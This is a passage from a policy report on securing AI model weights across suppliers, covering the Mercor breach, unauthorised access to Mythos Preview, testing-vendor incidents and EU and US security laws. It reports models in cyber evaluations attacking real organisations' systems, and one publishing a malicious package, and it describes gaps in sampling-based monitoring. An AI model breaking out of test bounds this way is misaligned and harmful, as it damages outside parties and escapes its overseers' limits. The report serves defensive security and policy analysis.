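Mercor is worth $10 billion, so it could afford a good security team and pay for a lot of damage. This counts against the idea that contractors neglect security because they lack money. Mercor's weak point was a shared tool that thousands of firms relied on but few had much reason to help secure. Meta's pause gave Mercor a financial reason to improve, because it risked losing a large customer, but it couldn't recover the data already lost.

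### From Mercor to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen.

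One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos had legitimate access to Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. The group combined this access with knowledge of Anthropic's usual practices, some of which the Mercor breach had revealed, according to a long extract from Bloomberg's article in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. Bloomberg didn't name the contractor's employer, so there is no basis for assuming it was Mercor.

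In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems.

| Link | What the intruders obtained | What a company confirmed | What is only reported or claimed |
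|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | Credentials and keys | LiteLLM confirmed an attack | The number of organisations affected |
| Mercor, by April 1 | Some of its data | Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM | Up to 4 terabytes stolen; customers' training data and project details exposed |
| Mythos Preview, April | Use of the model | Anthropic confirmed an investigation | Use of other unreleased models; help from the Mercor breach |

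The group could use Mythos Preview but did not have access to its weights. None of these accounts reports that anyone copied the weights of that model or any other. The files stayed where they were and Anthropic could still shut the group out, although some people called the incident a leak.

The unnamed source said that the group only wanted to play with new models and had avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source was either a participant or an acquaintance, and nobody outside Anthropic can check this account of the group's motives. A more hostile group with the same access could have used the model to look for flaws in other companies' software. Fortune (2026) reported two days after Bloomberg's article that the group was said to still have access.

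The Mercor breach probably made it easier for the group to find Mythos Preview. But the group had a member with working access to Anthropic's models, and might have found Mythos Preview without anything from Mercor. Tom's Hardware describes the sequence as one breach causing the next, which overstates the evidence for the last step.

The sequence still shows how several modest lapses can add up. A stolen credential at Mercor did not give access to Anthropic's systems, and a contractor's account was apparently never meant to give access to Mythos Preview. If the reporting is right, Anthropic could have stopped the group on its own by checking whether each account was entitled to use that model. A developer's own controls can therefore limit the damage from a weak supplier.

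### One testing firm and four developers

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies during tests run with Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test machines were online. Models that couldn't reach their fictional targets found real ones instead. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had led to a break-in, affecting three organisations.

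OpenAI also had an incident at Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on August 4 that Irregular had told it that a model had broken into a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

| Developer | When the tests took place | What its models reached | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April onwards; a further case in January | Systems of three organisations, plus the January case | July 30; September |
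| OpenAI | Not given | A real website | August 4 |
| Meta | Early July | An outside service, whose database the model changed | August 5 |
| Google | May | Systems of three companies | September 18 |

Irregular says these were all the same issue, and the open internet connection does seem to be common to all of them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the story is more about managing a supplier than about four developers losing control of four models.

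Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a narrower account, concentrating on a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a little-known real domain. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

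It also describes having to finish thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. In November, EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported what Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, had told Bloomberg. He said nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, mentioned time pressure, and said Irregular fixed the problem the same day.

Parts of this account are hard to reconcile with what the developers have disclosed. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three, and the matching name explains only one. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, which conflicts with the dates Anthropic and Meta give. If Anthropic's January case had the same cause, the error lasted or recurred for about six months before anyone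 noticed.

Irregular was also slow to say how far the problem went. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company declined on August 7 to say whether other customers were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that some security experts dismissed Irregular's explanation as spin, partly because it gave no total number of incidents. Irregular says it was waiting for its customers to comment first. That is a reasonable duty to a customer, but it means everyone else can't learn the full extent of the problem until the last customer comments.

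None of these incidents exposed model weights. Anthropic ran the tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or data. The incidents matter for weight security mainly because they show how little anyone monitored the tests. Someone who took over a tester's account could go unnoticed because the logs are already full of simulated attacks.

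Anthropic admits that it had mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run. If it had sampled 5 percent of those 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of the six bad ones. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts.

Better monitoring is possible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had its own incident in July, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions on the internet, which AISI had deliberately let them access. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

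Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the head of the firm that made this error also co-authored RAND's 2024 report. This overlap shows how few people the industry relies on for both its standards and its tests. It doesn't make RAND's security levels wrong, and those levels cover weights rather than test environments.

### Shared expertise and shared mistakes

A specialist that works for several developers can build more elaborate tests than most of them would build alone, and it can compare their models. When one developer discovers a problem, the specialist can also alert the others, which would have to find their own mistakes if they each ran their own tests. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about OpenAI's own case. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular.

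The disadvantage of a shared specialist is that one error reaches every customer. As an invented example, suppose four developers testing separately each have a 10 percent chance a year of a serious setup error, while a shared specialist has a 5 percent chance and passes any error on to all four.

| | Separate testing | Shared specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 34% | 5% |
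| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.01% | 5% |

The specialist is clearly better by the first two measures. It is worse only if simultaneous failures do much more harm than separate ones. That may not be true of accidents, but it could be true of a deliberate attack, because a spy who got into the specialist might gain access to unreleased models at all four developers. That prospect could attract an attacker who would ignore a tester with one customer.

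Dividing data work among several contractors doesn't spread a developer's risk very far if they all use the same software, such as LiteLLM. To find out whether they do, the developer would have to know what software its suppliers use, and perhaps what their suppliers use too.

Customers also have less power over a supplier that is hard to replace. Meta could pause its work with Mercor. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the break-ins, but that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would continue to work with Irregular. They may have judged that Irregular had fixed the problem, but so few firms can do this work that a threat to leave would not be very convincing.

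### How many breaches involve a third party

Outside AI, breaches through suppliers are common. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 30 percent of breaches involved a third party, double the previous year's share.

Verizon uses a broad definition, counting a breach if the intruder came through a business partner, if a supplier lost data it was holding for the victim, or if the intruder used a flaw in a supplier's software. Mercor's breach would count because of LiteLLM. The use of Mythos Preview would probably count too, because it involved a contractor's access. The break-ins at Irregular would not count as breaches of the developers, because nobody broke into the developers themselves. One supplier can also add many cases to the total, as in 2024, when thieves used stolen passwords to take data from about 165 customers of Snowflake, a data storage company.

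The 30 percent figure is the share of breaches that involve a supplier, not the chance that a supplier will cause one. If a company has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year and suppliers account for the same share of that risk, dropping every supplier would still leave a risk of about 7 percent. The figures cover breaches of every kind, mostly of ordinary business data, so they can't show how thieves would try to reach model weights.

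The third-party share of breaches can rise even if suppliers become no more dangerous. Suppose 30 of 100 breaches involve third parties. If companies improve their own defences and halve the other 70, the third-party share rises to 30 out of 65, or 46 percent, although the number of third-party breaches hasn't changed. A growing share at AI developers would therefore be weak evidence that attackers had switched to suppliers. Investigators would also need to see the number of attacks on suppliers rise.

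### Whether outside testers should get deeper access

If every outside account is a risk, a developer could reduce that risk by giving testers as little access as possible, but critics of the industry think testers already get too little.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article by Shakeel Hashim, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before release, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. Hashim argues that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should be the one to decide whether such a model is safe to release.

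He also cites the Mythos incident as a reason to doubt Anthropic's ability to guard dangerous models. But the incident also supports the opposite worry, because the group reportedly got in with the help of access meant for evaluating models.

How much security a developer gives up depends on the kind of access it grants. The entries below are inferences from what each kind of access allows.

| Access | What the tester could find out | What an account thief would gain |
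|---|---|---|
| Final version, safeguards on | Whether late repairs work | Early use of a protected model |
| Unreleased version, some safeguards off | What the model could do for a criminal | A capable hacking tool |
| Inspection or fine-tuning through the developer's interface | Hidden abilities; how easily training can undo refusals | A model trained to comply; some know-how |
| A copy of the weights | All of this, without the developer watching | The weights |

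The gap in the GPT-5.5 tests was in the first row. Letting AISI test the final version for longer would have added little risk, since almost anyone could use that version after release. The main drawback would have been a later release. Testing and security don't conflict much, at least for complaints like this one.

The conflict is sharper in the lower rows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's answers can miss serious faults, and that they need to examine its inner workings and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues propose ways to give testers this access without handing over the weights. Testers could send requests through an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's machines, or work at the developer's site, under legal duties of confidentiality. These proposals would keep testers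 out of the last row, where a mistake cannot be undone.

Testers who work on site don't need remote accounts or a test environment on someone else's network. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI announced in late 2026 that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. But an embedded tester may overhear research plans and see internal documents, so this arrangement protects weights better than know-how. The developer would need to treat embedded testers like employees with similar access, including running background checks, without gaining a veto over testers it finds inconvenient.

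Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- run tests in an isolated environment that by default connects only to the model, and check the isolation each time
- keep the keys to the model outside that environment
- have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin
- confirm that each task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when it isn't
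- tell the model what it must not do, rather than what it supposedly can't do
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds

These measures are sensible responses to what happened at Irregular, but most of them restrain the model, not a person misusing a tester's account. Keeping the keys separate would help against both. The list doesn't include limits on how many of a tester's staff may use a model or a requirement to close accounts when a contract ends, which seem most relevant to the April incident. Anthropic may impose such rules privately. OpenAI said in August that it would review how its testers handle credentials, along with isolation and monitoring.

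Stricter rules also make some tests less useful. Irregular argues that a test without internet access can underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who use the internet. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the test's limits. A tester with 48 hours to run thousands of simulations has little time to prepare those safeguards. A developer could make outside testing more thorough and safer by starting it several weeks earlier, but it would risk releasing its model after a competitor's.

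## Which laws and contracts set security duties, and for whom

An outside tester has to follow Anthropic's testing rules only as long as it wants the work. Laws can bind a company whether or not it agrees, but the main laws on frontier AI apply to companies that train models. They mostly affect hosts, data contractors and software suppliers only if a developer passes on its own duties by contract.

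### The EU's security commitment

The European Union's AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give those models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but a company can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that it complies. Signing the Code is optional and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to follow the Act.

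Each company that signs the Code must state in a Security Goal which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The Code defines the outsiders almost exactly as RAND defines an OC3 attacker, a professional team with up to €1 million, so a company can't aim to stop only hobbyists.

The Code is vaguer about insiders. It counts disgruntled employees, senior managers, planted spies, AI models that copy themselves out and accidental leaks as insider threats, but it doesn't specify how skilled an insider companies must defend against. Anthropic signed the Code, and its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Whether that standard satisfies the Code depends on how the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, interprets "insider". The Code also gives no budget or team size for state attackers,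 and a company must defend against them only if it expects them.

To meet its goal, a company should:

- keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights
- set alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage
- encrypt stored weights, and use confidential computing where appropriate
- check at least every six months who and what may use the weights
- limit how fast data can leave through interfaces, and how many people can bypass those limits
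- run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights

A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose, and may phase in measures as its model becomes more capable. The Code does not limit how many people may have direct access, whereas RAND suggested a limit of 50 at SL3.

Small firms can give less detail in their reports to the AI Office and put one board member in charge of oversight instead of a committee. But they have the same security commitment as large firms, so a start-up whose model falls under the rules has to plan for attackers with €1 million budgets, as Google does.

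A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible, because there is normally little reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. A private model could be worse than a public one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. Each stronger public release also exempts more private models.

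The AI Office receives each company's unredacted framework and a report on each model, including the Security Goal and the measures meant to meet it. The Code requires outside security reviews only where a company lacks the expertise to review its own security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and recall them since August 2, 2026. Under the Act, it can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

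Companies must also report a serious security breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code's definition of such a breach expressly includes the theft of weights, and it covers unauthorised access to weights in secure storage even if nobody is hurt.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

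California's SB 53 came first. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could accurately describe weak protection and still comply.

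California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. The fine is small. In the earlier example, where a developer would lose $1 billion in a breach, adding a $1 million fine to every breach would raise the optimal amount for it to spend on security by only about $22,000.

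SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy could copy a frontier model and use it for years without triggering a duty to report under this clause. The European rule would cover the same theft immediately. State officials are therefore unlikely to learn from these reports whether anyone has stolen a leading model.

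Under California's law, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish basic facts about its models, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish anything about protecting weights, and the law's civil fines apply only to large developers. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

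Thresholds based on training compute can miss capable models too. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token of training data. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek published R1's weights, but another developer could keep a similar model private and stay below both thresholds.

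*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections that the number of models above the American threshold will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the same maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that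 can make rules to carry it out, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office might eventually ask for more detail about how companies protect their weights.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it is the only one of the three laws to require annual independent audits. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to have a framework and hire an auditor from January 1, 2028. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, in the same words as California's.

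Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Akerman, another law firm, observes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audit should help, but the auditor has to decide only whether the company did what it promised, even if the promise was weak, and may not attempt a break-in to find out. Suitable auditors may also be hard to find. Irregular, for example, knows the subject well but earns money from testing for the developers it would audit, and the act doesn't specify whether that counts as a financial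 interest.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that only state attorneys general can enforce the three laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the Illinois bill, also lists the state's emergency management agency as an enforcer of that law. Both report that the Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue. Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

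### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

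None of these by itself sets a standard for protecting weights. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' models, didn't sign. An outside auditor could still uncover problems before the Illinois audits begin, if the companies let it examine how they store their weights.

### The rules applied to four organisations

In the table, the small developer earns less than $500 million a year and has a capable model that it keeps private.

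| Rule | Large frontier developer | Small developer | Inference host | Data contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Full security duty; the Code is one way to meet it | Same duty if its model counts as a systemic risk; the Code exempts it if a public model is better | Only through the developer | Only through the developer |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan for protecting weights | Above 10²⁶ operations, report incidents; otherwise nothing | Only through the developer's plan | Only through the developer's plan |
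| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Only through the developer's plan | Only through the developer's plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | Plan and yearly audit from 2028 | Incident reports above 10²⁶ operations; no audit | Only through the developer's plan and audit | Only through the developer's plan and audit |
| White House accord | Voluntary, for signatories | None | None unless it signed | None |

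Under New York's law, a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds on others' models isn't a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Google therefore has duties for Gemini, which it trains, but not for hosting Anthropic's Claude.

Under the European Code, a developer keeps a register of every place that stores its weights, so a developer that rents machines depends on its host to tell it where the weights are. The Code calls for background checks on contractors, but only on people who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control that access. Most people who write training examples for a firm like Mercor would not be covered. The developer also has to check training data for tampering, but this concerns the contractor's product more than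 its security.

Hosts and contractors have duties under other laws. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and larger cloud and data-centre companies to manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and to give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Privacy laws protect the personal data that contractors hold. The public knows how many Uber drivers were affected in three American states because state laws required notices about the drivers' data. No comparable American law would have required a public notice about the "incomplete models" that Fireworks' attackers reached.

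### Passing duties down by contract

RAND's SL2 asks a developer to review its suppliers, and SL3 requires those that could reach sensitive material to match its own security. Since most suppliers have no such duty in law, the developer has to put it in the contract. Useful terms would include:

- the attackers that the supplier must be able to stop, and the developer's right to test this
- a deadline in hours for reporting a breach, even before the supplier knows what the intruder took
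- a list of people with access, and a date on which their accounts close
- the same terms for the supplier's own suppliers

The last term would have mattered in the second Fireworks intrusion, which came through a supplier. Even a Fireworks customer with excellent contract terms would have had no direct claim on that supplier.

Contracts work best when the customer is larger than the supplier, as with Meta and Mercor. A 30-person developer renting machines from Amazon will probably have to accept Amazon's standard terms, and even a frontier developer may struggle to get special terms from a chat service with millions of other customers. Contracts are also private, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain any of these terms or whether the developer checks that the supplier follows them.

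### The defence department's experience with suppliers

The US defence department has spent years trying to extend security duties down a much longer supply chain. Since the end of 2017, its contractors have had to meet 110 security requirements if they handle what it calls controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that aren't secret but could help an enemy. At first the department mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019 its inspector general examined ten contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls.

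MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how unreliable self-assessment can be. In 2021 it scored itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year, a consultant it hired calculated the score as −142. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a case over this and other security failings.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme adds outside checks.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
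|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information in the most sensitive programmes | 134 | The government, every three years, after an outside Level 2 certificate |

A subcontractor's level depends mainly on the information it receives. A machine shop with 20 staff needs Level 2 if it gets controlled drawings, while a much larger firm that supplies only ordinary services may need Level 1. Each contractor must pass the rule on to its subcontractors. A subcontractor that handles controlled information under a Level 3 contract needs at least a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor, so the department accepts a lower standard than RAND's rule of equal security. Contractors that store controlled information in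 an outside cloud must use one that meets a separate federal standard.

Dividing duties by access to weights is better than dividing them by revenue and computing power, as the American AI laws do, because those measures don't show whether an intruder at a given firm could reach any weights. A rule based on access would put a small host with a frontier model's weights in a high category and a large labelling firm with no useful logins in a low one.

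CMMC has been slow to take effect, however. The department released the first version in January 2020 and planned to include it in all relevant contracts from October 2025. After complaints about cost and complexity, it reduced the number of levels from five to three in 2021. The requirements began to appear in contracts only in November 2025. Under the schedule, outside certification would become common a year later, and the rollout would finish in November 2028.

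The department estimated that getting and keeping an outside Level 2 certificate would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. This cost is largely fixed, as economic theory predicts, so it would take about 0.7 percent of revenue over that period from a firm earning $5 million a year, but less than 0.001 percent from one earning $5 billion. The estimates leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors were already supposed to meet them. For the 24 additional requirements at Level 3, the department expected a small firm to spend $2.7 million at the start and about $490,000 a year afterwards.

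In surveys for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so gains from alarming results, 4 percent of contractors considered themselves fully prepared in 2024 and 1 percent did in 2025. The fall may mean that firms learned how much was missing as the deadline approached. The headline figures combine small and large firms, so they can't show whether small ones were further behind.

Assessors were scarce too. The department expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside Level 2 certificate. If 100 assessment firms shared that work evenly over three years, each would have to issue about 250 certificates a year. AI developers have far fewer suppliers with sensitive access, so a similar programme for AI would need fewer assessors, though with rarer skills. It is too early to know whether CMMC has reduced theft, so for now it is mainly useful as evidence of how long such a programme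 takes and what it costs.

### Minimum standards and liability

A common minimum standard deals most directly with the weakest holder of a model, since it doesn't rely on that holder's own incentives. The main objection is cost, which might drive a small host out of the market and leave its customers dependent on a few large clouds. The developer could pay for a contractor's security, and in the earlier example it would profit from doing so. But a small company that trains its own capable model has no richer customer to pay for its security, so a strict standard without public money might stop it from keeping such a model.

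Tying the standard to access would reduce that cost, because a contractor could avoid the expensive level by giving up logins it doesn't need. Any fixed list of controls will also become outdated. The European approach handles this fairly well by specifying the kind of attacker companies must defend against and letting them replace individual measures, although it leaves more for the regulator to judge.

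Liability lets each firm find the cheapest way to prevent a loss, but it has little effect on firms that can't pay. Compulsory insurance is one answer. The contractor in the earlier example is worth $50 million and has a 20 percent chance of a breach that costs $1 billion. If that is its yearly risk, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, four times the company's value. Spending $34.7 million on security would lower the premium to about $45 million, which the contractor still couldn't afford for long. If only one breach in ten led to the weights, the premium without that spending would be $20 million. Insurance would therefore push the developer to cut off the contractor's route to its weights, because no one could insure the contractor at a reasonable price until then.

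Insurers would have trouble setting these premiums because they have almost no confirmed thefts to learn from. Making the developer liable for its suppliers' breaches is simpler, because the developer usually has money and decides who gets access. But someone still has to discover and trace the theft. A developer facing a very large bill would also have more reason to hide a theft, so this kind of liability would need to come with a duty to report thefts whether or not anyone was hurt.

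### Fewer copies and help from governments

Reducing the number of copies can lower the risk of a loss even if no one's security improves. Suppose five organisations hold the same weights and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing them in a year. The chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder at the same standard. A single large store would attract stronger attackers, but its risk would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel the benefit.

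That calculation covers one model. If the same few clouds held every developer's weights, one successful operation could steal them all. Those clouds would also gain power over which developers and customers could use advanced AI, and a government that wanted control would need to pressure fewer companies. Removing forgotten copies and unused accounts has neither drawback, so a developer should do that first. The European register of storage locations is useful mainly because a developer can use it to find what to remove.

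Even rich companies may not be able to stop state attackers alone. Gekker and colleagues found that the experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI systems as the top priority. The experts also wanted governments to share classified warnings with AI companies, adapt personnel vetting for people with sensitive access and invest in protection that no company could justify commercially. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some measures for protecting research know-how at the two highest security levels might be impossible without government help. They advise companies that may need those levels to start planning buildings, vetting and supplier checks years ahead.

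Help of this kind could make a developer dependent on the government that provides it. Officials who vet the developer's staff and design its data centres will know how to get in, which is a serious danger in a country where the state is a likely attacker. Foreign customers may also trust the company less. Much of the protection would be secret, so the public would have to trust that it worked. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027.

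Sharing warnings creates the least dependence, since a company can act on a warning without letting officials into its systems. But a contractor with 50 staff may have nobody cleared to read a classified warning, or nobody free to act on it. The developer might have to pass on whatever parts of the warning it is allowed to share, and suspend the contractor's accounts until the danger is over.
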